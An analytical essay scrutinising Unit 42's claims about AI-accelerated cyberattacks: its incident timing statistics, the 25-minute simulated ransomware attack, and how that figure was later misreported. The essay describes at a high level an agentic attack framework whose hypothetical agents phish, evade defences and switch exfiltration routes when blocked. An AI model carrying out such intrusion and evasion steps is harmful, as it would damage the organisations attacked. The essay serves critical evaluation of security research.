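# Unit 42's 2025 incident response report and its claims about AI-accelerated cyberattacks

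## 2021 to 2024: how Unit 42 measured the speed of real attacks

Unit 42 is the part of the American security company Palo Alto Networks that investigates breaches for clients and publishes research on attackers. According to its *Global Incident Response Report 2025*, published in February 2025, about half of the data thefts that Unit 42 investigated in 2024 happened within two days of the attacker getting in, and about a fifth within an hour. The report also describes a laboratory test in which Unit 42's researchers ran a simulated ransomware attack with the help of generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or audio on request) and reached the data theft stage in 25 minutes.

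Unit 42's incident figures go back to 2021, and the largest change in them came before 2024, so they don't establish that AI is the reason real attackers have become so fast.

### What an incident response firm sees

Incident response is the work of investigating, containing and repairing a breach. Unit 42 wrote that every one of its 2024 cases had grown serious enough that the client's own security staff called for help. Its data therefore leave out attacks that a firewall blocked, that an in-house team handled alone, or that nobody noticed. For the cases it does take, the firm gets the victim's logs and copies of its machines, which investigators can often use to reconstruct an attack hour by hour.

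Many of the cases involve ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Attackers often steal data as well, so that they can threaten to leak it even if the victim can restore the files from backups. In 2024, attackers stole data in 60% of Unit 42's extortion cases.

Unit 42's *Incident Response Report 2024* (2024) contains a timeline of one such attack, by a group using the Black Basta ransomware. The attackers got in half an hour after sending a phishing email, and 15 minutes later they were exploring the network. Ninety minutes after the email, they were gaining higher privileges and had opened a channel to their own server. They began taking data out six and a half hours after that. They then altered accounts and prepared their ransomware, which they launched 13 hours and 35 minutes after the email, with nearly 10,000 machines in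 reach. Most of this happened while the victim's security team was at home asleep.

Time to exfiltration is the time from the attacker's first compromise of the victim to the copying of stolen data out of the victim's systems. In the Black Basta case, the attackers got in at the half-hour mark and data began to leave at eight hours, so the time to exfiltration was seven and a half hours. It is unclear from the 2025 report whether the measurement ends when the copying starts or when it finishes. A later Palo Alto Networks post gives the end point as "confirmed data theft", which could also mean either.

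The measure excludes the preparation before entry and the encryption and bargaining after the theft. It therefore does not count some of the time AI can save attackers, such as when a criminal uses a chatbot to write phishing emails faster.

Unit 42 summarises its cases with the median, the middle value, with half the cases faster and half slower. A single eight-month intrusion would raise the average a lot but barely change the median. For the fastest quarter, Unit 42 gives the time by which a quarter of all cases had reached exfiltration. Dwell time is a separate measure that runs from the attacker's arrival until the victim notices, so an attacker who steals everything in an hour can still have a dwell time of a month.

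### The figures

| Year | Median time to exfiltration | Fastest quarter | Other published share | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 days | under 15 hours | none | 26.5 days |
| 2023 | 2 days | none | about 45% within a day | 13 days |
| 2024 | about 2 days | under 5 hours | 19% within an hour | 7 days |

Sources disagree about the year of the nine-day median in the first row. The 2024 report dates it to "just two years ago", which could mean 2021, two years before the 2023 data, or 2022, two years before publication. Unit 42's *Today’s Attack Trends* (2024), a blog post from the same month, gives the year as 2021, but an infographic page from Palo Alto Networks gives it as 2022. The full 2024 report does not resolve this, since its chapter on speed has no overall median for 2022.

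Whether the nine-day median dates from 2021 or 2022 matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the median was still nine days in 2022, the whole fall took place in the first year in which anyone could use a capable chatbot. If the figure is from 2021, some or even most of the fall may have come before that. The earlier date is better supported because Unit 42 states it outright in the blog post and used 2021 as its baseline again when it compared fastest quarters in the 2025 report. But without a 2022 median, nobody outside the company can say how the fall divides between the two years.

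Whichever dating is used, the median had reached two days by 2023 and stayed there, so the typical theft did not get noticeably faster in the year the 2025 report covers. The report's evidence of acceleration comes from the fastest quarter of thefts, which took under 15 hours in 2021 and under five in 2024 (Unit 42 later put the figure at 72 minutes for 2025). Without figures for 2022 or 2023, the comparison cannot show when the drop happened.

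The 2024 figures also seem to show a cluster of very fast thefts followed by a long tail of slow ones. About 19% of thefts came within the first hour and 25% within five hours, so only about 6% came between one hour and five. Another quarter came between five hours and two days, and the remaining half took longer. The median of two days seems to fall where cases are fairly spread out.

Some attacks are quick because the attackers hardly have to move through a network. Unit 42's *Incident Response Report*, a web edition of the 2024 report that the company updated that year, describes the 2023 thefts from users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The stolen files were on the internet-facing server that the attackers broke into, so the criminal group CL0P could automate the break-in and the theft together, with almost no time between them. Most MOVEit thefts happened too early to be included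 in the 2024 figures, but similar attacks would count as thefts within the first hour.

Unit 42 used three cases in its 2025 report to illustrate the speed of attacks. The ransomware group RansomHub entered a municipal government's network through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity, and stole 500 gigabytes of data within seven hours. Another attacker got into a university's remote-access account by guessing the password, found an unprotected machine, and stole data and deployed ransomware within 18 hours. Muddled Libra, also known as Scattered Spider, tricked a service provider's helpdesk and had control of a highly privileged network account 40 minutes later.

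Unit 42 does not attribute the speed of any of the three attacks to AI. It mentions weak logins, a missing security tool and a persuasive caller. None of the three is an example of data theft in under an hour. The times of seven and 18 hours are both outside the fastest quarter, and Muddled Libra's 40 minutes covers only the time it took to reach a privileged account, before the theft.

### Where the numbers come from

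Unit 42 based its 2025 report on more than 500 cases it worked between October 2023 and December 2024, plus older cases going back to 2021. The report's figures for "2024" may therefore cover the fifteen months from October 2023. About 80% of the victims were in the United States, and the clients ranged from organisations with fewer than 50 staff to governments and companies with more than 100,000.

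Unit 42 was fairly open about the limits of this data. It noted a shift towards larger clients with more mature security, which could change both how long attacks take and how soon anyone notices them. It also wrote that it had deliberately emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends, and that for some topics this meant looking at smaller parts of the data. Unit 42 corrected for some distortions as well. For instance, after a serious flaw was discovered in Palo Alto Networks' own firewall software, it offered customers help checking for break-ins, which left the flaw overrepresented in its caseload. It adjusted for this "in places", but didn't say whether those included the timing figures.

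The biggest omission is the number of cases behind each timing figure. It must be below 500, because roughly a quarter of the 2024 investigations were what Unit 42 classes as network intrusions, where it found no malicious activity beyond the break-in and so had no theft to time. Other victims will have lost data at a time nobody could establish. If Unit 42 timed 100 thefts, a share of 19% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and only six cases would separate the one-hour figure from the five-hour figure.

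The security company Sophos (2025) analysed more than 400 of its own cases from 2024. In ransomware, data theft and extortion cases, it found a median of 72.98 hours, about three days, between the start of an attack and exfiltration. That is slower than Unit 42's two days but similar, and the two firms have different clients, so the general picture looks sound. Sophos also made its work easier to check than Unit 42 did by releasing the 2024 case dataset to the public with its full report, *It takes two* (2025).

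### Why the median fell

In its 2025 report, Unit 42 attributes faster attacks to automation, ransomware-as-a-service and generative AI, but does not estimate how much each contributed. In the executive summary, it links the rising speed of intrusions to automation and streamlined hacking tools, and treats AI as a separate trend, writing that early observations show how AI can increase the scale and speed of attacks. Unit 42 did not publish a comparison of cases in which attackers used AI with cases in which they did not, which it would need to show that AI had shortened these times.

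Some attackers probably saved time with AI, but there is very little evidence that it explains the median's fall from nine days to two by 2023. In its 2024 report, which covers 2023, Unit 42 saw signs that attackers were using AI to work at larger scale, and it thought AI could speed up their movements inside a network. But it judged AI more useful for helping to write malware than for creating it alone, and wrote that such uses generally still needed a knowledgeable human operator. A year later, it called criminal use of generative AI "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

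Ransomware-as-a-service is better documented. Unit 42's *Incident Response Report 2022* (2022) describes it as an arrangement in which developers supply ransomware to other criminals for a monthly fee or a share of the ransoms. Unit 42 was then tracking at least 56 active groups of this kind. A market also grew alongside them in which brokers break into companies and sell the access.

IBM's X-Force security team studied more than 150 ransomware cases from 2019 to 2021, before any of the current chatbots existed. VentureBeat (2022) reported that the average attack shortened by 94%, from over two months to a little more than three days, and that IBM's researchers put this down largely to access brokers and ransomware-as-a-service. According to IBM's own analysis, attacks in 2019 took 1,600 hours on average, mainly because a group called TrickBot would stay in a network for a long time before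 passing its access to a ransomware operator, so a quicker handover was enough to cut weeks from an attack.

IBM's figures are averages, and they cover attacks up to the ransomware stage, while Unit 42's stop at data theft. IBM's figures also end in the year Unit 42's series begins. They do not explain the fall from 2021 to 2023, but they show that a reorganised criminal market can produce an even larger speed-up without generative AI. Ordinary automation can also speed up the fastest attacks without it, as the MOVEit thefts showed.

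The overall median could also have fallen because the mix of cases changed, even if no attacker became faster. In cases without extortion, the median time to exfiltration was under a day in both 2022 and 2023, although Unit 42 had expected extortion cases to be the fastest. Because the median of a combined group lies between the medians of its parts, and the overall median in 2023 was two days, the extortion cases must have had a median of two days or more. If thefts without extortion became a larger part of the caseload, the overall median would fall even if both kinds of attacker kept the same pace. Cloud cases could have a similar effect. They rose from 6% of the caseload in 2021 to 16.6% in 2023, and the 2025 report includes several thefts from cloud storage in which attackers took the data in less than a day. Unit 42 has not published the shares that would show how much either shift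 contributed.

Changes in the mix of cases can shorten reported dwell times. Sophos reported that its overall dwell time halved in 2024, from four days to two, and attributed this largely to adding cases from its monitoring service to the data. In its incident response cases, dwell time for ransomware stayed at four days. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, recorded a median of 21 days in 2021 and 16 in 2022, according to ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023), and 10 days in 2023. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the 2023 drop was probably due to a rise in ransomware's share of cases, from 18% to 23%.

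Earlier detection is the remaining possible explanation. Time to exfiltration can be measured only when a theft succeeds, so if defenders remove a slow attacker before any data leaves, that case drops out of the calculation. The thefts still counted are then faster on the whole.

In a hypothetical example, nine attacks reach exfiltration after 0.5, 0.8, 4, 20, 48, 90, 150, 200 and 400 hours, so the median is 48 hours. If defenders improve and stop the two slowest attackers before they steal anything, the median of the seven remaining thefts is 20 hours, and the share that took less than an hour rises from 22% to 29%. No attacker sped up, and the victims as a group are better off, but anyone who reads only the timing figures would conclude that attacks had become much faster.

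There are signs that Unit 42's clients began detecting attacks earlier. Dwell time fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and seven in 2024. Network intrusions, the cases with no further malicious activity, grew from 14% of investigations in the 2022 report to about 25% in 2024, and Unit 42 took this to mean that some clients were "calling us earlier in the attack chain". But dwell time can also fall because attackers work faster. Unit 42 wrote in 2022 that clients most often learned of a ransomware attack from the ransom note, so a gang that finishes sooner is discovered sooner, even if the client's defences haven't improved.

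A rough calculation, which is not Unit 42's, suggests how much of the change earlier detection could explain. It fits a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale) to the two published points for 2021, when a quarter of thefts happened within 15 hours and half within nine days. It then assumes that defenders stop the slowest 30% of those thefts and that the remaining attackers keep the same pace. The median drops to about two days, and the fastest quarter of thefts now happen within a little over five hours. Both results are close to the 2024 figures. Unit 42 has published nothing to show that defenders stopped as many as 30%, and the true curve may have a different shape. The calculation also puts only about 12% of thefts in the first hour, while Unit 42 found 19%. The quickest attackers may really have become faster, or automated thefts may have made up more of the caseload.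 The gap could also be chance if Unit 42 timed only a hundred or so thefts.

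## November 2024 to May 2025: the simulated attack that took 25 minutes

The 25-minute figure seems to have first appeared as a forecast in Palo Alto Networks' blog post *Unit 42 Predicts the Year of Disruption and Other Top Threats in 2025* (21 November 2024). Three months later, Unit 42 published the same number as a laboratory result. The figure does not come from Unit 42's casework.

### The forecast

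In the November post, Unit 42 expected time to exfiltration to keep falling in 2025, "dropping as low as 25 minutes for some incidents". The post doesn't mention a test. Palo Alto Networks' publishing record shows the page was last edited the day before it went online, so this is the original wording. *The Ransomware Speed Crisis* (De Angelo, 2025) later linked to the page as evidence that some attacks finish in 25 minutes, although the page only predicted this.

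Unit 42 also predicted in the post that attackers would begin developing and testing generative AI in 2025 for use over the next three to five years, perhaps including agents that could attack on their own. That timeline is somewhat at odds with 25-minute thefts in the same year, although Unit 42 also expected simpler uses of AI, such as automated reconnaissance and personalised phishing, to save attackers time.

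The post sums up the forecast as "over 100x faster attacks in just three years", which doesn't quite match its own numbers. Attacks that took two days in 2023 and 25 minutes in 2025 would be 115 times faster over two years, while the drop from nine days in 2021 would make them 518 times faster over four. Unit 42 seems to have combined the multiple since 2023 with roughly the period since 2021.

The company had been making forecasts of this kind for at least two months. *The AI Paradox* (Joseph, 2024), a September 2024 slide deck by a Palo Alto Networks engineer, puts the time to compromise a victim and take its data at nine days in 2021–22 and one day "today", and projects 20 minutes for 2026 onwards. The same slide shows the time to build ransomware falling from 12 hours to three, and projects 15 minutes. It gives no method for any of these numbers.

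The company repeated the historical figures from that series at a press briefing on 5 December 2024. Newsbytes.PH's *Palo Alto warns against AI attacks, deepfakes, supply chain threats in 2025* reports that the company again gave one day as the 2024 time for compromise and exfiltration, half the median that Unit 42 published in February 2025. The article does not include the 25-minute figure or describe a test. Steven Scheurmann, a regional vice president, attributed the company's predictions to the data it collects from nearly 100,000 customers.

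Unit 42 has not said when it ran the simulation. Its researchers may already have had the result in November and published it as a forecast without mentioning its source. That would explain why the two numbers match exactly, and Michael Sikorski and Jamie Williams are credited on both the predictions and the February report. If the test came later, the match would be quite a coincidence unless the forecast influenced how the researchers set up the test.

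### The result

The February 2025 report describes the simulation in four sentences and a two-bar chart. Unit 42 claimed that AI lets attackers finish in minutes what used to take days or weeks. It wrote that "to test this", its researchers simulated a ransomware attack using generative AI at each stage. Time to exfiltration fell from the median of two days to 25 minutes, "about 100 times faster". Unit 42 called the results "lab-based" but argued that such speed would still make it hard for organisations to respond in time.

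Unit 42's "more evolutionary than revolutionary" judgement comes from the same chapter. Unit 42 had explained the phrase in 2024, in the summary of an earlier report on generative AI, where it said that attackers were using AI to improve techniques they already knew and had not invented new kinds of attack. It had also admitted that it was hard to tell how much attackers used AI at all, because attacks aren't labelled as using AI. So although Unit 42 ran the 25-minute test, it did not think that real attackers had changed their methods very much yet.

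The launch announcement, *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (Rubin, 2025), described the test more strongly, as "a controlled experiment" which found that AI-assisted attacks "could reduce" the time to 25 minutes. In science, a controlled experiment has a comparison group, and Unit 42 has not described one. Rubin, who leads Unit 42's consulting and threat intelligence work, may only have meant that the attack took place in a contained setting.

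### Where "100 times" comes from

Unit 42 compared the 25 minutes its simulated attack took in the laboratory with two days, the median time for the real thefts it investigated. Two days is 2,880 minutes, or about 115 times as long, which Unit 42 rounded down to "about 100". Unit 42 doesn't describe running the same attack on the same network without AI.

The chart's two-day bar is the median from real investigations, but only the sentence introducing the chart explains this. The caption describes the speed of a simulated attack "before and after using AI-assisted techniques", so a reader could easily think the researchers had timed both.

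How many times faster the simulation was depends almost entirely on which real attacks Unit 42 compares it with. For the fastest quarter of attacks in 2024, the February report gives only "under five hours". BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*, which covers the next year's report, gives the more exact figure of 285 minutes.

| Comparison | Minutes | Divided by 25 |
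|---|---|---|
| Median of real cases, 2021 | 12,960 | about 518 |
| Median of real cases, 2024 | 2,880 | about 115 |
| "One day", from the company's late-2024 presentations | 1,440 | about 58 |
| Fastest quarter of real cases, 2024 | 285 | about 11 |
| Fastest fifth of real cases, 2024 | under 60 | under 2.4 |

The last row is an upper limit. Some of the real thefts that took less than an hour may have taken less than 25 minutes, in which case the simulation was slower than those attacks.

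None of these ratios measures what AI contributed. Real attackers sleep, wait for someone to buy their access, work on several victims at once and search for files worth stealing. A team in a laboratory has one target and no reason to wait, so it would probably be much faster than the two-day median even without AI. The Black Basta gang had already taken only seven and a half hours, less than a sixth of the median, and the automated MOVEit thefts were faster still.

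The last row could also make the simulation look less impressive than it was. Many of the real thefts that took under an hour may have been simple, such as thefts from a single exposed server. Finishing in 25 minutes was harder if Unit 42's researchers had to work through a realistic company network. Whether they did is one of several details that Unit 42 has not published.

### What is missing

The February report's section on data and methodology covers only the real cases. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025), published on 14 May, discusses the simulation again but adds very little about how the test worked.

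Neither publication names the AI models. This matters because Unit 42's own tests in 2024 had found models to be poor at writing malicious code. Palo Alto Networks' *The Unit 42 Threat Frontier* reports that when researchers asked for samples, they got programs that could do only one task at a time and broke easily, and some that didn't work at all. The researchers often had to debug the code, and the AI was bad at finding its own mistakes. The models in the simulation may have been better, since models were improving quickly. If they weren't, somebody had to repair the code, either during the 25 minutes or beforehand.

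Using generative AI "at each stage" could mean that software ran the whole attack while the researchers watched, or equally that an experienced penetration tester occasionally asked a chatbot for help. In May the company described the speed-up as "powered entirely by AI", which suggests the first, but it did not say what decisions people made or what they had prepared in advance.

Unit 42 also did not describe the network or its defences, so it's unclear how many machines the researchers attacked, whether those machines ran detection software, and whether anyone was trying to stop the attack. The missing detail about defences is probably the most important gap, because an attacker who faces none can skip the slow work of staying hidden. A test on an undefended network would therefore be weak evidence of how the same attack would go at a company with a competent security team.

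Unit 42 also does not give the number of runs. The 25 minutes could be a typical time over many runs, the best of, say, 50 attempts, or the only attempt that succeeded. Comparing a best time with the median of real cases would exaggerate the difference even if everything else were equal.

Unit 42 did not say how much data the researchers stole. Moving 500 gigabytes, the amount RansomHub stole from the municipal government, in 25 minutes would need a connection of about 2.7 gigabits per second, even if the copying took up the entire attack. Many companies' internet links are slower than that, so the researchers probably either stole much less or stopped timing when the first data left.

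It isn't certain when the 25 minutes began. In February, Unit 42 used its usual term, time to exfiltration, which is normally measured from the initial compromise. But it also described a "rapid progression from reconnaissance to exploitation", and reconnaissance comes before compromise. The May post gives the span as "from initial compromise to data exfiltration". If that is right, any time AI saved in preparing the attack cannot explain the result.

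Preparing an attack can take a while even with AI. For the Threat Frontier report, Unit 42 staff cloned their boss's voice for a fake helpdesk call. They spent two minutes setting up an account, eight finding a recording and 15 editing it, and the software took about three minutes to process it. Making that one fake voice took about 28 minutes, longer than the entire 25-minute simulated ransomware attack.

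Unit 42 does sometimes document its experiments in detail, as it did with the voice test and again in April 2026 with Zealot, an AI system for attacking test cloud environments that it presented as a "transparent, reproducible framework". No comparable account of the 25-minute simulation seems to exist. The closest match by title is a white paper from January 2026, Palo Alto Networks' *The 25-Minute Ransomware Attack* (2026), which the company advertises as a "real-time attack timeline" showing where older security products fail. Palo Alto Networks' *Ransomware Attacks* (2026), a post promoting the white paper, presents the timeline as a demonstration of the company's own detection product. Neither the post nor the white paper's download page mentions the laboratory test.

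Unit 42 doesn't say how many runs it did, how large the network was, how much data there was or when the clock started. These details would help a reader judge the result and would be of very little help to a ransomware gang. Unit 42 has a good reason not to publish everything, because a full account of a fast automated attack would be useful to criminals, but this doesn't explain most of the gaps.

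### A test that would isolate AI's effect

To find out how much time AI saves, Unit 42 would need to time the same attack with and without it. Several teams of similar skill would attack identical copies of a network with the same defences, starting from the same point of entry and looking for the same files. Unit 42 would randomly choose which teams could use AI. Each team would attack the network only once, because knowing its layout would make a second attempt faster.

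A third group of teams should have conventional scripts but no AI. Criminals have automated parts of their work for years, so comparing AI only with people typing commands by hand would credit AI with time savings that ordinary software already provides.

The researchers would decide before the first run when timing starts and ends, for instance at first access and when a set amount of data has left the network. They would also have to report the runs that failed or that defenders stopped. If AI made attackers faster but got them caught more often, readers could not see the second effect from the times of successful attacks alone.

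If the AI teams in such a test took 25 minutes, the teams with scripts 40 minutes, and the teams with neither two hours, AI would have made the attack 4.8 times faster than manual work and 1.6 times faster than ordinary automation. These numbers are invented, but they would be consistent with everything Unit 42 has published, including the factor of 115.

The test could also show a much larger advantage from using AI. Unit 42's result doesn't rule out that the teams without AI would need a whole day, or would fail altogether because they lacked a skill the AI supplied.

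### The agentic attack framework

By May 2025, the company was using the term "agentic AI" to describe the simulation, meaning AI that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human direction. The February report attributes the result only to generative AI and does not mention agents in connection with it.

Palo Alto Networks wrote that Unit 42 had been "researching and developing" a framework for such attacks. The company expected criminals to build a specialised agent for each stage of the attack chain and link them so that each could adjust to what had happened so far. The post covers seven agents: reconnaissance, initial access, execution (running the attacker's code), persistence (keeping access after a clean-up), evasion of defences, discovery of what is on the network, and exfiltration. None of the seven is for encrypting files, although the company called the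 25-minute simulation "a complete ransomware attack".

For each stage, the post contrasts a traditional method with an agentic one and gives an example. One imaginary agent reads a company's job adverts to learn which software the company uses. Another sends a finance chief a phishing email, gets no answer, and tries again in a more casual tone on a different channel. A third loses its route for smuggling data out partway through the theft and switches to another. The post's general point is that an agent can try something else by itself when a step fails, while a human attacker would have to stop and rework the plan.

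These examples are hypothetical. The company did not present any of them as a log from its framework or a real intrusion, and it gave no times or success rates for the individual agents.

The post doesn't directly say that the seven agents carried out the 25-minute attack, though a reader would naturally conclude that they did. It first describes the attack as a simulation that used AI at every stage. Later, after describing the exfiltration agent, the company wrote that "this kind of automation" had made the simulation possible, and that agentic AI had "compressed a full attack lifecycle into a single lunch break". The researchers may have used an early version of the framework, but the post's wording is vague enough to also fit a test in which people used ordinary AI tools at each stage.

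By then, Unit 42 had built what it called "one example" of an agentic attack framework. The 25 minutes is the post's only measurement involving an AI-run attack. The claim that criminals would soon run whole campaigns with chains of agents was a forecast. The company listed some AI use it had already seen from real attackers, including deepfakes in helpdesk scams and chatbots in ransom negotiations, but it gave no evidence that either had shortened the time to data theft.

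The post also ends more cautiously than it begins. Near the top, the company wrote of a "100x increase in speed", but in its closing advice it wrote that AI was still an "amplifier for traditional attack techniques" and that the basic strategies for detection and response still worked.

### The case for running it

If the 25 minutes were timed honestly, even a single successful run shows that by early 2025 AI-assisted researchers could get from a first compromise to stolen data that quickly in at least one environment. That is believable, given that nearly a fifth of real thefts in 2024 took under an hour. It matters for defenders whose procedures assume they will have a day or two to react.

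The company also planned to use its agentic framework in purple teaming, in which a red team of attackers and a blue team of defenders work together to find weaknesses. It argued that faster attacks would let it run more simulations in the same time. By November 2025 it was selling a similar service. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 AI Threat Readiness* (2025) describes how Unit 42's staff carry out AI-assisted attacks alongside the client's security team, while both sides watch the logs and alerts during the attack.

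The client in an exercise like that wants to know how long its staff take to notice the intruder and shut off access, and whether they manage it before the intruder gets the data out. A drill at a 25-minute pace can show this regardless of how much of the speed comes from AI, so it doesn't need a comparison with attacks run without AI. The datasheet for the service nevertheless opens with the claim that AI can speed up attacks by 100 times, and cites the February report.

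## May 2025 to mid-2026: how the figures were repeated and changed

Over the following year, Palo Alto Networks used the 25-minute result in testimony to Congress, in sales material and on a call with investors. Some of these accounts were accurate, but others presented the result as the speed of real attacks. In December 2025 the company told a congressional committee that real data thefts had become 100 times faster, a claim that its own incident data contradict.

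### Accurate accounts

Wendi Whitmore, the company's chief security intelligence officer, testified to the House Homeland Security Committee on 28 May 2025. In her *Written Testimony* (Whitmore, 2025), she said that "in a controlled experiment" researchers had found AI-assisted attacks could cut the time to exfiltration to 25 minutes, a 100-fold increase in speed. She gave the figures from real incidents separately, including that the fastest quarter of thefts had become three times faster since 2021.

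Whitmore was also cautious about agentic AI, telling the committee that it would be able to carry out multi-step attacks by itself "in the future". Two weeks earlier, however, the company's blog had credited agentic AI with the 25-minute result. Her description of the test closely matched the launch announcement, including the doubtful word "controlled".

In August 2025 Palo Alto Networks published a guide for chief information security officers, *Five Security Concerns for CISOs and How to Address Them* (2025). It attributes the 25 minutes to Unit 42's "internal simulations" and correctly calls the two-day figure a median. The plural may mean that Unit 42 ran the test more than once, but the guide doesn't give a number. In the guide, the company also took the fall in dwell time from 13 days to seven as a sign that attackers were moving faster, but earlier detection would have the same effect.

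Some trade press coverage was also accurate. Williams's (2025) SecurityBrief UK article on the February report, *Cyber report warns of AI-driven threats & quicker attacks*, kept the phrase "controlled experiment".

### A mean in place of a median

Unit 42's incident reports give the nine-day and two-day figures as medians. In its 14 May 2025 post about the agentic attack framework, Palo Alto Networks called them the "mean time to exfiltrate" and cited the 2025 report.

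The mean and median can differ widely. In the hypothetical set of nine attacks used earlier, the median is 48 hours but the mean is about 101, because one attack took 400 hours. Thefts tend to include some very slow cases like this, so a mean of two days would suggest that well over half of them took less than two days, whereas Unit 42 had found only that about half did.

The company also wrote that the drop came "following the introduction of AI technologies". The timing may be right, but the wording suggests that AI caused the drop, and Unit 42 has not published evidence for that. On the sign-up page for its *2025 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2025), Palo Alto Networks similarly promises to explain how attackers use "AI and advanced tactics" to reach exfiltration within an hour, but Unit 42 never said how many of those thefts involved AI.

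Other publications repeated the post's use of "mean". CXO Insight ME, a trade magazine, ran the post almost unchanged under a staff byline in August 2025. SC Media repeated "mean time" and added its own mistake, reporting that attackers were using agentic AI in ransom negotiations. The company had written that they were using generative AI, which could be as simple as a criminal asking a chatbot to improve an email.

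### A laboratory time becomes a real one

De Angelo's company post of 24 September 2025 doesn't mention the laboratory test. In it, De Angelo used the predictions from November 2024 both as evidence of what was already happening and as a forecast. De Angelo first cited them when writing that some attacks already finish in as little as 25 minutes. A few sentences later, De Angelo linked to the same page and wrote that experts predicted some incidents could take under 30 minutes "by 2025", although that year was nearly three-quarters over.

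De Angelo also described the change from nine days to 25 minutes as a 100-fold acceleration, but the ratio is about 518. De Angelo probably copied the company's "100x" without checking it, since someone trying to exaggerate would have used the bigger number.

A more serious problem is that this comparison sets a typical attack from 2021 against the fastest attacks of 2025. In the hypothetical set of nine attacks, the median is 48 hours and the fastest takes half an hour, so the same method would show a 96-fold speedup even though no attacks had become faster. To show that the fastest attacks had become faster, the company would need the fastest times from 2021, which it has not published.

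Some real attacks may well finish in 25 minutes, since the automated MOVEit thefts were even faster. But the company supported the claim with a forecast when it could have checked its own case files.

By January 2026, Palo Alto Networks was presenting its November 2024 forecast of a 25-minute attack as current fact, although it had not published a real case that took 25 minutes. On the download page for its white paper on the 25-minute attack, the company stated that ransomware attacks "now complete in as little as 25 minutes". As in the forecast, it put the speed-up over three years at more than 100 times.

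In February 2026 De Angelo wrote another post to promote the white paper. Under the label "Unit 42 data", Palo Alto Networks listed a mean of nine days for 2021, two days for 2023, and "Fastest attacks completed in 25 minutes" for 2024. This is probably the most misleading version, because it replaces the 2024 median with the 25-minute figure. The median was still about two days, so including it would have shown no change from 2023.

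The meaning of the 25 minutes also changed. Unit 42's simulation ended when data left the network. On the white paper page, the figure is the time taken by a complete ransomware attack, and the company offers to show customers how to stop the encryption. De Angelo's February post opens with an imaginary victim who discovers an attack 25 minutes after encryption began.

### The second testimony

Whitmore testified again on 10 December 2025, this time to the House Financial Services Committee. In her *Written Testimony* (Whitmore, 2025), she said that real attacks had become faster over the past year and that their time from compromise to exfiltration was "now 100x faster than four years ago".

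The December claim of a 100-fold speedup over four years takes 2021 as its starting point. Between 2021 and 2024, Unit 42's median time to data theft fell by a factor of 4.5, and the time for the fastest quarter fell by a factor of three, as Whitmore had told the other committee in May. For the claim to be true of the median, half of all thefts would have to happen within about two hours and ten minutes; for the fastest quarter, the time would have to be about nine minutes. Unit 42's 2025 figure for the fastest quarter, published two months after the hearing, was 72 minutes. That is roughly 12 times faster than in 2021, a big change but far short of 100 times.

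The figure of 100 most likely came from the simulation. In the May testimony, "three times faster than in 2021" and "a 100x increase in speed" appear in neighbouring bullet points, and someone shortening the text could easily have merged them.

The next paragraph of the December testimony describes the simulation without calling it one. Whitmore wrote that "recent Palo Alto Networks research" shows agentic AI can compress a multi-day ransomware campaign into roughly 25 minutes. The testimony omits the words "controlled experiment", and a committee member would have had to follow a link to the May blog post to learn that this was a test. Whitmore also included reconnaissance in the 25 minutes, while the blog post counts from the initial compromise.

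PYMNTS's trade-press report on the hearing, *Capitol Hill Confronts AI’s Growing Grip on Financial Services*, quotes from the sentence containing the 100-fold claim.

### "Earlier this year"

Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, mentioned the simulation on an earnings call on 2 June 2026. According to the corrected transcript, *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he said that "earlier this year" Unit 42's researchers had simulated a ransomware campaign from initial entry to data exfiltration in 25 minutes.

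Arora had just discussed Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had tested before its wider release. He said that models like Mythos could carry out whole attack campaigns autonomously, and that the simulation demonstrated the acceleration. An investor could reasonably have concluded that Unit 42 had run the simulation in 2026 with such a model.

Arora was probably referring to the old test. The time and the span are identical to those published in February 2025, and he gave no details of a new test. Much stronger models would probably not take exactly as long as those available by early 2025. He can't have meant the company's fiscal year either, because it began in August 2025, months after the result came out. FIR Risk's *E81*, a debrief on Unit 42's February 2026 report, lists a 25-minute simulation alongside that report's new figures, so he may have taken the date from a newer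 document that repeated the old result.

The company tested new models in 2026, but the tests it described measured how quickly it could find flaws with them, not how long an attacker would need to get from a first compromise to stolen data. Arora told investors that early access to advanced models had let the company do a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Human Oversight* (2026) describes work with Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and reports that the company disclosed 26 catalogued vulnerabilities covering 75 separate issues in a single month.

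Whichever models Unit 42 used for the simulation were at least 15 months old by the time of the call, so the 25-minute figure is not evidence of what Mythos can do, though a stronger model might well be faster. MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* repeats Arora's remark without any date, directly after his comments on Mythos.

### Retellings by others

In April 2026, Halcyon, a company that sells ransomware protection, published a white paper on agentic AI titled *When the Attacker Never Sleeps* (Hayslip, 2026). According to the paper, when a channel for moving the data out was blocked partway through Unit 42's simulation, the agent switched to another and finished without setting off any alerts.

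Unit 42 never reported this. The story comes from the May 2025 blog post, where the company gave it as an example of what an exfiltration agent might do. Hayslip probably made the mistake because the example comes directly after the sentences about the 25-minute simulation. The mistake makes the result look much stronger, because in Hayslip's version the AI beat the network's defences, and Unit 42 has not said whether the network in its test had any.

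Hayslip was otherwise fairly cautious. He wrote mostly about what agentic AI "could" do, noted that the test took place in a controlled environment, and advised companies to keep up basic protections such as patching. The white paper also has a smaller error, giving the share of thefts completed within an hour as 20% in the text and 29% in a graphic.

The figure has also appeared in academic work. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), Unit 42's framework "shows that agents can complete the full ransomware lifecycle in about 25 minutes". The survey treats the framework and the simulation as the same thing, which the company implied but never stated outright. It also applies the result to the full lifecycle, although Unit 42 timed the attack only up to the data theft, and it repeats the word "mean". A researcher who finds the number there might assume that it comes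 from a documented experiment.

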